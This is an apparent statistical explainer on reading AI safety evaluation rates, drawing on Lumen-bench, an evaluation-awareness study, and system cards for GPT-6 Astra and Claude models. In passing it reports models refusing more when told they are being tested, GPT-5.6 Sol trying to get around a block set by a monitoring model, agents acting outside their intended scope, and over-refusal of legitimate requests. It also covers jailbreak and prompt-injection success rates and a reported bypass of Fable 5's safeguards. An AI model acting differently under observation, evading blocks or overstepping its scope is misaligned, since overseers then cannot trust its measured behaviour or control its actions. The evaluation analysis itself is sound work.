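All of this assumes independent trials, but the 6,480 trials in Lumen-bench are not independent because they are 60 versions of each of 108 scenarios. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.046% for 0 failures in 6,480 trials. As with the prompts in RefusalBench, it is safer to count each scenario once. With 0 in 108, the bound is 2.7%, about 60 times as high. This bound applies to the share of similar scenarios in which the AI model would fail at least one of the 60 versions, and the failure rate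 per trial can't be higher than that share.

Resampling the data doesn't help, since every resample of a list of zeros is also all zeros. Dahir (2026) had the same problem in *SomaliBench Eval* with two AI models that refused all 100 harmful prompts in English. The resampling interval ran from 100% to 100%, so Dahir used the Wilson interval, a standard formula that gave 96% to 100%.

Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 made no tool calls in the main test, so their zeros don't depend on the judge. But an AI model that couldn't use the tools would also have scored zero. To check for this, Bonás and colleagues gave every AI model 11 legitimate tasks, such as paying an authorised invoice, in all five languages and under both system prompts. Gemini completed all 110 trials, GPT-5.4 completed 87 and Claude Haiku 4.5 completed 61. Gemini's zero is therefore the best evidence of an AI model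 that can do the work but declines the harmful version.

### Borrowing failures from other AI models

When an AI model has no failures, its partial-pooling estimate depends heavily on the other AI models. The table shows the expected failure rate for an AI model with no failures in 300 independent trials, under three invented populations it could come from. Each rate is calculated by integrating over the random effect, as in the worked calculation.

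| Centre (log-odds) | Standard deviation | Average rate in the population | Estimate after 0 failures in 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −8 | 2 | 0.23% | 0.05% |
| −4 | 2 | 6.8% | 0.22% |
| −4 | 0.5 | 2.0% | 0.95% |

The evidence about the AI model itself is the same in every row, but the highest estimate is about 18 times the lowest. The last row gives a much higher estimate than the row above it, despite having a lower average. Under the equation, the clean record is mostly luck if the other AI models are all alike, but if they differ widely, it is easy to believe that this one really is safer.

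More trials lower the estimates, but the group still affects them. With 6,480 independent clean trials, the estimates in the first two rows fall to 0.008% and 0.019%. The second is still more than twice the first, although they now differ by only about 0.01 percentage points.

A developer might reasonably object to this, since its AI model has never failed and the published rate is above zero only because competitors' models have failed. If the evaluator had tested safer competing models, the same AI model would have received a better score.

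A statistician would reply that a clean record is partly luck, and that the other AI models' results show how much luck to expect. Suppose 30 AI models all have a true failure rate of 1%, and an evaluator tests each on 100 prompts. About 11 of them will have no failures. Their developers would all like to publish 0%, but these models are no safer than the other 19. Pooling would correctly move all 30 estimates towards 1%. It also helps developers whose AI model was unlucky, such as the one in the worked calculation that failed two prompts in ten.

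The statistician is right when the test is small, the question is how the AI model will behave in future, and nothing known beforehand sets the model apart from the group. If something does set it apart, the developer is right. For example, if the developer's model has a filter that blocks harmful tool calls and the other models have none, their results are a poor guide to its failure rate. The evaluator should then include the filter in the equation or compare the model only with others that have one.

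The developer is also right if the published figure is meant to record what happened. The observed count was 0 in 300, so an evaluator who publishes only 0.22% is giving a forecast instead. Publishing the count, the upper bound and the pooled estimate together avoids the dispute, as long as the report names the group used to calculate the pooled estimate.

### A test cue that works in the same direction everywhere

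*Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (Garg, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) studied whether AI models refuse more often when told they are being tested. Four openly available AI models responded to 199 harmful and 200 benign prompts in English and five Indic languages (Hindi, Bengali, Tamil, Telugu and Kannada). Each prompt was given in every language with five different introductions, or cues. Another AI model sorted the 47,880 responses into refusals and answers.

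The baseline cue said only that the AI model was a helpful assistant. The strongest cue added that the conversation was a formal safety evaluation and that unsafe responses would count as failures. This addition raised refusals of harmful prompts by 13.8 percentage points on average. Refusals rose in all 24 combinations of AI model and language, by 2.5 to 25.1 points, and the increase was statistically significant in 23.

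Mentioning monitoring alone had much less effect. A note that responses were being logged to improve the product raised refusals by 2.5 points. Saying instead that a safety team would review the logs raised them by another 4.6 points. Under the strongest cue, refusals of benign prompts rose by only 3.9 points, so the extra caution applied mostly to harmful prompts.

The average effect of 13.8 points has the right direction for all four AI models tested. A safety test that a model can recognise will probably overstate how often that model refuses harmful requests in ordinary use, at least for models like these. The average is a less reliable guide to the size of the effect, which, averaged over the six languages, was 10.5 points for Gemma-3-27B and 18.4 for Qwen3-32B.

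### Language effects that cancel out

Garg and colleagues also estimated the effect of language with a pooled logistic regression, using GEE to allow for repeated prompts. Kannada had an odds ratio of 0.97 compared with English, with a 95% interval from 0.79 to 1.20. Someone who read only that line would conclude that harmful requests in Kannada and English get about the same treatment. The separate estimates are very different:

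| AI model | Effect of the test cue, average over languages (points) | Kannada minus English, baseline cue (points) | Odds ratio, Kannada against English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | +10.5 | +21.1 | 5.31 |
| Qwen3-32B | +18.4 | −17.1 | 0.59 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | +15.7 | −10.1 | 0.64 |
| Sarvam-M | +10.6 | −4.5 | 0.85 |
| All four | +13.8 | −2.6 | 0.97 |

Gemma refused more of the harmful prompts in Kannada (93.0%) than in English (71.9%), while Qwen3 refused fewer in Kannada (63.8%) than in English (80.9%). A company serving Kannada speakers would want to know how the model it was installing behaves, and the pooled odds ratio doesn't show that. The ratio's narrow interval is also misleading, because it looks like good evidence that language makes no difference. Like the narrower interval in RefusalBench, it accounts only for uncertainty from the choice of prompts.

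The researchers noted that the pooled language figures average opposite effects, and they published all 20 comparisons of an Indic language with English. Ten were significant after correction for multiple testing. In three of these, Gemma refused more often in Hindi, Telugu and Kannada than in English, and in the other seven, the two Qwen models refused less often. Even a significant pooled effect could mislead, since the pooled odds ratio for Tamil was 0.67 but Gemma's was 1.10.

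Some of these differences may come from measurement errors. A native Telugu speaker disagreed with 68 of 320 labels from the AI judge, and in all 68 cases the judge had labeled an answer as a refusal. Gemma's high refusal rate in Telugu may therefore be partly an error. Qwen2.5 reached its output limit in about a fifth of its responses to harmful prompts in Telugu and Kannada, which may also have affected its labels. The judge was much more accurate in Kannada, and neither problem explains the gap between Gemma and Qwen3 in that language.

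On benign prompts, the same analysis found more refusals in the Indic language than in English in all 20 comparisons. Within a single study, a pooled language effect can therefore be sound for one kind of prompt and useless for the other.

Lumen-bench has a milder case. Under the ethical prompt, seven AI models failed more often in Mandarin than in English, nine failed less often and 14 had the same rate in both. The average failure rate was still higher in Mandarin, at about 3.0% compared with 1.4% in English, but it depends heavily on two Llama models. For a separate check, Bonás and colleagues removed the AI models with missing results, which happened to be those two. The average rate in Mandarin was then 0.19 percentage points lower than in English.

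The direction of an effect can also depend on what the evaluator counts. All four AI models in Dahir's study refused fewer harmful prompts in Somali than in English, by 40 to 93 percentage points, but only two gave harmful help more often in Somali, by 10 and 12 points. One gave harmful help equally often in both languages, and Aya-23-8B gave it less often in Somali (4% of the time, compared with 17% in English). Most of the lost refusals became text too garbled or off-topic to count as either refusal or help.

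### When a pooled effect can stand for one AI model

The mixed models so far have given every AI model the same effect on the log-odds scale. A random slope lets the effect differ between AI models:

logit(p_ij) = b + u_j + (c + v_j)x_ij

Here x_ij is 1 when the trial has the feature of interest, such as the test cue, and 0 when it doesn't. The average effect is c, and v_j is the difference between AI model j's effect and that average. If the v_j follow a bell curve with standard deviation t, the ratio c/t determines what share of AI models are likely to have an effect in the opposite direction from the average.

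The published odds ratios are enough for a rough estimate of how much each effect varies across AI models. For the test cue, the four AI models' effects have a mean of 1.01 on the log-odds scale and a standard deviation of 0.16. The mean is six standard deviations from zero, so a reversal would be very surprising. For Kannada, the mean is 0.13 and the standard deviation is 1.04, which implies that about 45% of AI models would refuse less often in Kannada than in English. The exact percentage means little, because four AI models are far too few to estimate t. Still, it would be misleading to quote the average effect of Kannada as if it applied to any one of them.

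An interaction test checks whether the effects differ by more than chance. The analyst gives each AI model its own effect and checks whether the equation fits significantly better. For Kannada, the effects for Gemma and Qwen3 are more than seven standard errors apart, assuming the two estimates are independent. A non-significant result is weaker evidence and doesn't prove that the AI models respond alike, since a small study can easily miss a real difference.

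Whether the cue's effect differs between models can also depend on the scale. In Kannada, the test cue raised Gemma's refusal rate by 5 percentage points and Qwen3's by 25, which looks like a large interaction, but the odds ratios are fairly close, at 3.7 and 4.6. Gemma already refused 93% of the prompts, so its rate could rise by at most 7 points. Percentage points are the better scale for a buyer who cares about how many harmful requests get through.

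When there are only a few AI models, a table listing each model's effect and its interval is better than either method, because readers can see whether the signs agree and whether the differences are large enough to matter. The main results table in Lumen-bench combines the two system prompts, so it can't show whether the odds ratio of 11.47 is typical of the 27 AI models or an average of very different effects. Bonás and colleagues have released the individual results, so anyone can check.

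Even four effects with the same sign are weak grounds for a forecast. The formula from the worked calculation gives a 95% prediction interval of about zero to 28 points for the test cue's effect on a fifth AI model from the same population. The four models tested were all mid-sized and openly available, and Garg and colleagues switched off the reasoning mode in the two that had one, so the interval is a poor guide to how a leading commercial AI model would respond.

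## The GPT-6 Astra and Claude system cards: what developers' published rates measure

Many of the published safety rates for the leading commercial AI models come from their developers. A developer can test its model with and without filters and run tens of thousands of prompts. It also chooses the prompts, the grader and the conditions, which limits what an outsider can conclude. OpenAI's September 2026 system card for GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's July card for Claude Opus 5 describe these choices fairly openly.

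### Prompts chosen because earlier AI models failed

OpenAI's main safety test, the Production Benchmarks, uses conversations that represent difficult cases from real use. It measures the safe completion rate, which is the share of responses that OpenAI's policies allow. OpenAI introduced the test because its models were already scoring near the maximum on the previous one. Anthropic similarly included a section of experimental, higher-difficulty evaluations in a Claude system card from early 2026.

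Hard prompts can let evaluators detect an improvement with fewer prompts. Suppose a new release halves the failure rate. If the rate falls from 0.2% to 0.1%, an evaluator needs about 23,500 prompts per model to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. If it falls from 40% to 20% on a harder set, about 80 prompts per model are enough.

A test set built from an older model's failures is biased against that model. Suppose an old release and a new one each fail on 2% of all requests, and their failures are unrelated. If an evaluator tests both on only the requests that the old release got wrong, the old release will fail on all of them and the new one on 2%. The new release will look 50 times safer, even though the two are equally safe overall. OpenAI's selection is probably much less strict than this, but it is biased in the same direction.

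The bias is easier to see in OpenAI's test of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around an AI model's safety training. OpenAI had other AI models write the jailbreaks, with instructions to defeat past GPT models. The table gives the share of jailbreaks that each model refused.

| Category | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, high risk | 5.8% | 97.3% | 85.8% | 73.8% |
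| Biology, severe | 10.3% | 98.2% | 81.3% | 73.0% |
| Violence, moderate | 21.6% | 94.7% | 89.5% | 77.0% |
| Violence, severe | 48.3% | 98.3% | 90.5% | 89.3% |
| Cybersecurity | 59.0% | 91.5% | 79.8% | 87.5% |

On a separate OpenAI test of biology refusals, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 94.3% for safety on the most severe prompts, so the 5.8% does not mean that it helps with 94% of dangerous biology requests. OpenAI also gives 95% intervals, such as 3.6% to 8.1% around the 5.8%, whose widths suggest roughly 400 prompts per category. These intervals cover only chance variation in which prompts the attacker wrote.

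Half of the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to train Astra. This tests whether Astra had only learned to resist familiar attacks, but it doesn't remove the bias against older models. The comparison among the three GPT-6 models is fairer because the attackers targeted their predecessors. Astra refused the most in every category. Sol did better than Luna on biology but worse on cybersecurity, though OpenAI warns that some of Luna's higher scores may come from its tendency to refuse legitimate requests too.

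A hard prompt set can therefore show which of several AI models handles difficult cases best, provided the way the prompts were chosen doesn't favor any of them. OpenAI separately forecasts the failure rate in ordinary use by simulating past traffic.

### Rates without the surrounding safeguards

OpenAI runs its main safety tests without system-level safeguards such as filters, to check that the AI model's own behavior is good enough. The resulting rate shows roughly what would happen if the filters missed everything. Filters normally reduce harmful responses and add some mistaken refusals, so a rate measured without them tends to overstate the harm that reaches users and understate over-refusal.

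This holds only if the prompts and the grading stay the same. Without safeguards, Astra scored 99.8% for safety on OpenAI's severe biology prompts and 97.0% on its dual-use prompts. When SecureBio used BioTIER to test Astra with safeguards on, the model refused only 82.9% of the requests it should have declined. The lower rate presumably comes from the different prompts and grading, not from the safeguards. OpenAI's test can count a response as safe even if it isn't a refusal, while BioTIER counts only blocked requests and replies that don't substantively answer.

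GPT-5.6 Sol scored lower than Astra on both tests, with 94.3% on OpenAI's severe prompts and 66.2% on BioTIER. Astra also refused more harmless biology requests than GPT-5.6 Sol did, with the rate rising from 1.1% to 2.2% in OpenAI's test and from about 1% to 4.7% in SecureBio's. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) nevertheless describes Astra as better both at handling unsafe requests and at avoiding unnecessary refusals. Astra can be better overall and still refuse more harmless biology requests because the overall rate covers many subjects, so the biology figures are more relevant to a biology lab.

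Written instructions can matter as much as filters. In one set of tests, OpenAI had its models work in simulated offices and counted unintended outcomes, such as unauthorized purchases or data leaks. It ran the tests with and without a confirmation policy, which tells the model when to ask the user for approval.

| | GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-5.6 Terra | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
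| Without the policy | 19.7% | 13.5% | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| With the policy (default for users) | 7.2% | 5.7% | 8.0% | 3.0% |

GPT-5.6 Sol's failure rate is 5.5 times Astra's without the policy and 2.7 times with it. The first row applies to a company that builds its own agent and writes no such policy, and the second to one that uses OpenAI's product as supplied. Luna is the worst of the four without the policy, but Sol is the worst with it.

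The UK AI Security Institute found that wording alone had a larger effect. In simulated security exercises whose instructions did not mention internet access, Astra took actions outside the intended scope in 60 of 499 runs (12%). When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500 (0.4%). Reporting either percentage as "Astra's rate" would omit how much the rate depended on the instructions.

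The rate can also depend on the user's level of access. Astra completed 2.4% of a set of tasks that involve demonstrating a software flaw under standard access, compared with 92% under Daybreak Blue, OpenAI's program for approved security defenders.

### Claude on the API and on claude.ai

Anthropic tested Opus 5 in the same two ways as Fable 5.1, on the API with no system prompt and on claude.ai with the site's own. The Opus 5 card gives these results, again for single requests in seven languages:

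| AI model | Harmless responses, API | Harmless responses, claude.ai | Over-refusal, API | Over-refusal, claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 96.34% (±0.16) | 98.54% (±0.14) | 0.09% (±0.02) | 0.47% (±0.08) |
| Sonnet 5 | 96.65% (±0.15) | 99.20% (±0.07) | 0.59% (±0.05) | 1.54% (±0.10) |
| Fable 5 | 96.94% (±0.21) | 98.51% (±0.14) | 0.01% (±0.01) | 0.49% (±0.07) |
| Mythos 5 | 97.09% (±0.20) | not offered | 0.03% (±0.02) | not offered |
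| Opus 4.8 | 97.46% (±0.13) | 98.79% (±0.09) | 0.35% (±0.04) | 0.55% (±0.06) |

Sonnet 5 ranks fourth of five for harmless responses on the API but first on claude.ai. It also has by far the highest over-refusal rate there, so part of its lead may come from being more cautious in general.

The ratio between the API and claude.ai rates varies by model. Opus 5 gave harmful responses 2.5 times as often on the API as on claude.ai. The ratio is about 4 for Sonnet 5 and about 11 for Fable 5.1, as calculated from Fable 5.1's own card. Someone who knows a new Claude model's API rate can guess that its claude.ai rate will be lower, but not by how much.

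The system prompt may not explain the whole difference. Anthropic's API figure for Opus 5 combines runs with and without "thinking" (reasoning before the answer), while claude.ai always uses it. A developer who uses only one of those settings gets a rate the card doesn't give. The system prompt is probably still the main cause. Fable 5 also improves on claude.ai, by 1.6 points, and the widths of its margins suggest Anthropic used the same thinking setting in both places.

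If those margins are ordinary 95% margins for independent responses, they imply that Opus 5's rates come from about 53,000 responses on the API and 28,000 on claude.ai. But if Anthropic sent every request in all seven languages and under both thinking settings, the API figure is based on only about 3,800 different requests. In the worst case, where the model responds the same way to all 14 versions of a request, the margin for generalizing to similar requests would be 0.6 points rather than 0.16. The 1.1-point gap between Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 would still be too large to attribute to sampling error, but the 0.3-point gap between Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 might not be.

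Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards, according to Anthropic's launch announcement, yet their harmless-response rates on the API differ by 0.15 points. That difference is within the margins of error and is probably noise. Anthropic describes Opus 5's over-refusal rate on claude.ai as the best in the table, but it leads Fable 5 by only 0.02 points.

An overall rate can also hide large differences between topics. Opus 5 gave harmless responses to every single-turn child safety prompt. It failed more often than recent Claude models mainly on prompts about illegal substances and disordered eating, where it sometimes gave more practical detail than was wise. In longer conversations about child safety, it behaved appropriately throughout in 86% (±4) of conversations on the API and 99% (±2) on claude.ai.

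Even the claude.ai column doesn't exactly match what users of the website experience, because Anthropic ran these tests without its real-time safeguards. At launch, those safeguards triggered in under 5% of Fable 5 sessions on average.

### One AI model, four accuracy rates

Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues (2026), in *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured*, made a similar comparison from outside OpenAI. They put 401 multiple-choice questions to GPT-5.3 Instant through OpenAI's API and through the ChatGPT website, with web search on and off. They asked each question three times under each condition, for 4,812 responses. The questions came from BBQ, which tests for social bias, and SafetyBench, which covers seven kinds of safety problem. The results are rates of correct answers, not refusal rates.

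| | API, no search | ChatGPT, no search | API, search | ChatGPT, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ | 81.9% | 79.1% | 77.8% | 75.9% |
| SafetyBench | 88.5% | 85.9% | 80.6% | 84.4% |

On SafetyBench, the API was ahead by 2.6 points without search and behind by 3.8 with it. An evaluator who tested only the API without search would have reported the highest of the four rates and missed that search makes the answers worse.

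On SafetyBench without search, a website response was 97% as likely to be correct as an API response (85.9% against 88.5%). The researchers overstate the difference, concluding from their mixed model's odds ratio of 0.53 that a website response was roughly half as likely to be correct. That ratio compares odds rather than probabilities, and it applies to a single question because the mixed model has a random effect for each question. The average rates give an odds ratio of 0.79. The worked calculation shows the same gap between the two kinds of effect, with AI models in place of questions.

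Some of the difference between the interfaces is randomness. Without search, two tries at the same SafetyBench question gave different answers 4.3% of the time on the API and 8.2% on the website. When one try was on the API and the other on the website, the answers differed 10.3% of the time, so the interface seems to add some disagreement beyond randomness. Encarnación and colleagues deliberately left the system prompts and other product features as they were, so the study can't show which of them causes the difference. It also covers only logged-out users during a single week.

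There is much less evidence on refusals. GPT-5.3 Instant declined to answer only six times in the whole study, on four BBQ questions. It refused three of those questions on only one of three tries under the same condition. This inconsistency is a reason to repeat prompts, but six refusals are too few to estimate how reliable the model's safeguards are.

### From one attempt to many

OpenAI reports that Astra resisted 99.79% of attempts in an internal test of indirect prompt injection, in which an agent reads material containing malicious instructions. This is an average failure rate of 0.21% per attempt. The chance of at least one failure over many attempts also depends on how the risk is spread across scenarios, just as it depended on the spread across prompts for AI models A and B in the refusal example.

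Suppose first that every scenario carries the same risk and that attempts are independent. The chance of at least one failure in 1,000 attempts is then

1 − 0.9979^1000 = 88%

Now suppose that 0.21% of scenarios always fail and the rest never do. The average per attempt is the same. But 1,000 attempts at one scenario all end the same way, so for a scenario picked at random the chance of a failure stays at 0.21%. Other patterns with the same average fall in between:

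| How the risk is spread | 1 attempt | 15 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scenarios fail 0.21% of the time | 0.21% | 3.1% | 88% |
| 21% of scenarios fail 1% of the time, the rest never | 0.21% | 2.9% | 21% |
| 2.1% of scenarios fail 10% of the time, the rest never | 0.21% | 1.7% | 2.1% |
| 0.21% of scenarios always fail, the rest never | 0.21% | 0.21% | 0.21% |

The chance of at least one failure in n independent attempts at a randomly chosen scenario is the average of 1 − (1 − p)^n across scenarios, where p is each scenario's own failure rate. Putting the average rate into the formula instead gives the first row, which is the highest possible value for independent attempts. An attacker who learns from each unsuccessful attempt could exceed it.

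The table assumes that every attempt uses the same scenario. If each of the 1,000 attempts uses a new scenario drawn at random, the chance of at least one failure is 88% in every row. So the same 0.21% rate can mean a small risk for a company whose agent faces one threat repeatedly and a large risk for a company whose agent faces a thousand unrelated threats.

The simplest solution is to measure repeated attempts directly. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems for weaknesses, did this for OpenAI with a set of 1,810 attacks. It estimated that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed in 8.5% of scenarios for Astra and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The 8.5% figure implies that the average attack success rate per attempt against Astra in that test was between 0.6% (if all scenarios are equally risky) and 8.5% (if attacks in each scenario either always succeed or never do).

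The choice of measure also affects how large the improvement looks. In OpenAI's internal test, the failure rate per attempt fell 18-fold, from 3.77% to 0.21%. In Gray Swan's test, the failure rate over 15 attempts fell about threefold. The attacks were different, so the two results don't conflict, but a reader who saw only the first would probably overestimate the protection against a persistent attacker.

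Even when a test records no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate depends on the unit counted. OpenAI tested dots, an always-on agent built on Astra, in 100 simulated sessions containing a total of 16,600 malicious emails, none of which succeeded. By the rule of three, the upper bound is 0.018% per malicious email if the emails are independent, but 3% per session. A company that plans to leave the agent running needs the per-session figure.

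### Why scores move between cards

OpenAI warns that scores from earlier cards are generally not comparable with those for Astra, because OpenAI's policies, graders and datasets change. It therefore runs the current tests on older models too. Those comparisons help customers choose between the models on sale at the time. But OpenAI tests the latest version of each older model, which may differ from the version it launched. If GPT-5.6 Sol's rate differs between two cards, an outsider can't tell whether the model or the test has changed.

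Small updates to a test can noticeably change a model's measured rate. OpenAI published the Astra card on September 3 and added results from slightly updated alignment tests on September 22. In one test, a separate AI model had blocked a command and told the agent not to try anything similar. The older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had a 5% rate of trying to get around the block in the first version and a 7.3% rate in the second. In another test, its rate of attacking a system it should have left alone rose from 55.4% to 59.6%. Astra made no such attempts in either version of either test, so it ranked better than Sol throughout.

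Anthropic's cards include the same warning about routine updates, so subtracting one card's harmless-response rate from another's doesn't measure the change between models. The published rates fall from 97.84% for Claude Mythos Preview to 96.34% for Opus 5 and 94.67% for Fable 5.1. Some of that decline is real. In its card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports that the new model gave undesirable responses to harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models.

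An overall rate can change simply because an evaluation covers different subjects. According to *Section 8*, a summary of the appendix to the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic had added a category for illegal and controlled substances, split one category in two and merged two others. Suppose a model gives harmless responses 99% of the time in each of 15 equally weighted areas. If the developer adds a sixteenth area where the rate is 80%, the overall rate falls to 97.8%, even though the model hasn't changed.

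Developers have good reasons to keep revising their tests. OpenAI dropped two older prompt-injection tests because recent AI models scored nearly perfectly on them. When a developer changes its policy on what a model may say, a grader that follows the old policy will mark some correct responses as failures. OpenAI also corrected Astra's scores on a health benchmark after finding that it had misconfigured the test.

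Outsiders can't use these rates to follow one developer's progress over time or compare two developers. A developer could partly solve this problem by running one unchanged older AI model through both the old test and the new one. Readers would then at least see how much the change of test shifted that model's rate.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's rates are even harder to compare with each other because the companies don't always count the same things. In simulated conversations about mental health, OpenAI reports the share of individual messages that follow its policies, while Anthropic counts whole conversations, so the same 95% rate would describe very different behavior.

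A card's name may not identify a single set of results. OpenAI revised the Astra card on three dates in September 2026, and its *Deployment safety* page lists later additions, including one for GPT-6.1 Terra and an October update for GPT-6 Sol and Luna. Anyone who quotes a rate from a card should give the version date as well as the model's name.

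## Claude Fable 5's safeguards: one average per session, very different rates by task

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, with classifiers that checked requests in certain fields and stopped the model from answering those they flagged. Anthropic said this happened in under 5% of sessions on average. Independent testers reported much higher rates that month. Vals AI, which runs benchmarks of economically useful work, found that Fable 5 refused nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. On Agents' Last Exam, the refusal rate was about 35% of tasks. All three figures can be correct because each is an average over a different mix of work.

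### What happened to a flagged request

The classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, the development of leading AI models, and distillation, which means training another AI model on Claude's answers. Anthropic tuned them to be cautious. It later explained in its August post on the biology safeguards that it had launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked so that people in other fields could start using it sooner.

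The result of a classifier flag depended on how the customer accessed the model. On the website and in the apps, Claude Opus 4.8, a weaker model, answered instead and the user saw a notice, according to Anthropic's system card for Fable 5. By default, the API returned a refusal with a reason, but programmers could opt in to the same fallback.

For the first two days, a count of fallbacks would also have missed the safeguard for AI development. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes the original system card, which said that this safeguard would be invisible to users and would make Fable 5 less effective by means such as modifying the prompt, rather than by switching AI models. By June 11 Anthropic had replaced it with a classifier that triggers a visible fallback. That change could have raised the fallback rate even if Anthropic restricted the same requests as before.

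### Why 5%, 35% and nearly 100% can all be true

The law of total probability says that an overall rate is the sum, over every kind of session, of how common that kind is multiplied by its own rate:

P(fallback) = Σ P(kind) × P(fallback | kind)

Here are 10,000 invented sessions:

| Kind of session | Sessions | Fallback rate | Sessions with a fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing and office work | 7,000 | 0.2% | 14 |
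| Ordinary coding | 2,600 | 2% | 52 |
| Biology and chemistry | 250 | 96% | 240 |
| Cybersecurity | 150 | 96% | 144 |
| All | 10,000 | 4.5% | 450 |

The overall fallback rate is 4.5%, but no kind of session has a rate close to that. Biology, chemistry and cybersecurity make up 4% of sessions and account for 85% of fallbacks.

Even if the rates for each type of task stay the same, the overall rate depends on the mix. If 35% of a benchmark's tasks concern biology or cybersecurity and the rest are ordinary coding, the classifiers flag about 35% of tasks. If the share is 6.5%, they flag about 8%, the rate that the testing firm Artificial Analysis recorded on its Intelligence Index, a composite of ten tests. On a test with only biology and cybersecurity questions, the rate is 96%.

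If the classifiers triggered in nearly every session about biology or cybersecurity but in under 5% of sessions overall, those subjects can't have made up much more than 5% of sessions. Anthropic's published average therefore mostly reflects sessions about other subjects.

### Sessions, requests, tasks and customers

Suppose every session contains 20 requests and 5% of sessions have at least one fallback. If each of those sessions has exactly one fallback, the rate per request is 0.25%. If every request in them triggers a fallback, the rate per request is 5%. The session rate is the same in both cases, so it can't show whether Fable 5 failed to answer one request in an affected session or all of them.

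Agent tasks give the classifiers many more chances to trigger. If each step of a 200-step task has an independent 0.2% chance of being flagged, about a third of these tasks will be flagged at least once, even if none is mainly about a restricted subject. The 35% rate on Agents' Last Exam is similar, but the flags there fell on science questions, so the choice of subjects probably explains much of it.

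The effect on customers depends on how the fallbacks are spread. Suppose 1,000 customers each run 20 sessions, and 4.5% of all sessions have a fallback. If every session carries the same independent risk, about 60% of customers will have at least one fallback. But the overall rate is also 4.5% if 45 customers have a fallback in every session and the other 955 never do. A biology lab among those 45 could not use the average for planning.

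Heavy users can distort the average the other way. Suppose a security firm runs 1,000 sessions, all with fallbacks, while 100 other customers run ten sessions each and have no fallbacks. The per-session rate is then 50%, although only one of the 101 customers is affected.

### How to score an answer from another AI model

Evaluators scoring Fable 5 had to decide what to do when Opus 4.8 answered instead or no model did. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes three approaches, each with a different estimand (the quantity the score is meant to measure).

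| Scoring | Evaluator | Estimand |
|---|---|---|
| Blend the fallback answers in | Artificial Analysis, Vals AI | How well the product does for a customer with the fallback switched on |
| Count refusals as failures | Vals AI | How well it does for an API customer without the fallback |
| Separate the tasks | Agents' Last Exam | How well Fable 5 does on the tasks it completes alone |

Vals AI published both a blended score and a score that counts refusals as failures. On its overall index, the two were nearly the same, at 75.14% and 74.92%. On GPQA Diamond, a test of hard science questions, counting refusals as failures lowered the score from 93.18% to 55.56% and moved Fable 5 from second place to 94th. The 37.6-point gap is the share of questions that Fable 5 refused and Opus 4.8 then answered correctly, so the classifiers must have flagged at least that share of the benchmark.

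Separating the diverted tasks from the rest comes closest to measuring Fable 5 itself, but the classifiers determined which tasks remained. On Agents' Last Exam, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled alone, compared with 23.8% for GPT-5.5 and 15.8% for Opus 4.8. On the diverted tasks, the pass rate was 17.6%. Those tasks may have been harder or easier than the others, so the drop of about five points doesn't measure how much the fallback lowered the pass rate.

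The published figures for that test are also slightly inconsistent. If 35% of tasks were diverted, the weighted average of the two pass rates would be 21.0%, but the reported composite was 22.0%, which would require only about 15% to have been diverted. The evaluators may have grouped or weighted the tasks differently for the composite, but either way, 35% can't be assumed to be the weight used.

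To measure how much the classifiers reduce performance, an evaluator needs the same AI model without them. Outsiders could not make this comparison in June because Anthropic gave Claude Mythos 5, the version with some safeguards lifted, only to selected partners. The benchmark table in Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* has one such comparison for the next release. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a coding test, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%. The two have identical weights (the numbers a model learns in training), so the gap probably comes mostly from the safeguards.

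In the same table, Fable 5.1 scored 31.4% on AutomationBench, a test of business workflows, and Fable 5 scored 17.1%. Where the safeguards intervened, Fable 5 got a zero, while an Opus model completed the task for Fable 5.1. Some of the 14-point improvement may therefore come from the different treatment of flagged tasks rather than from progress in the model itself.

Safety rates have the same problem, except that refusing a harmful request counts as a success. Suppose an evaluator sends 100 harmful cybersecurity prompts and the classifiers catch 95. Opus 4.8, the fallback model, helps with four of those 95, and Fable 5 helps with two of the other five. The failure rate is 6% for the product with fallback and 2% for the API without it. Fable 5's own failure rate is 40% on the five prompts that reached it, but those are the ones the classifiers were worst at recognizing, so 40% would be a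 poor estimate of its rate with the classifiers off.

### New classifiers, same AI model

Three days after Fable 5 went on sale, the US government placed export controls on it. Amazon researchers had found a way around its cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic suspended access on June 12 and restored it on July 1 with a new classifier. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the classifier blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it also flags benign requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

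The announcement doesn't say how much more often. The blog rentierdigital reported that 69% of its author's test tasks went to Opus 4.8, as did nine of 12 tasks in a test by BridgeMind. Nine of 12 is 75%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 47% to 91% even if the tasks were independent. Neither test used a random sample of coding work, so the results show that some programmers were badly affected but not how many.

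The August 7 update to the biology classifier cut biology fallbacks by 85%, which let Fable 5 handle many more questions about symptoms, lab results and schoolwork. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to an Opus model, which by then was Opus 5.

Two such changes can move the average in opposite directions, as the invented sessions show. Suppose the July classifier raised the rate for ordinary coding from 2% to 6%. That adds 104 fallbacks and raises the overall rate from 4.5% to 5.5%, because coding sessions are so common. An 85% cut in biology fallbacks then removes 204 and lowers the overall rate to 3.5%. The model's weights and the 96% cybersecurity rate stay the same throughout. Of the 250 biology sessions, 36 still have a fallback, and if all 36 belong to professional researchers, the update hasn't helped them.

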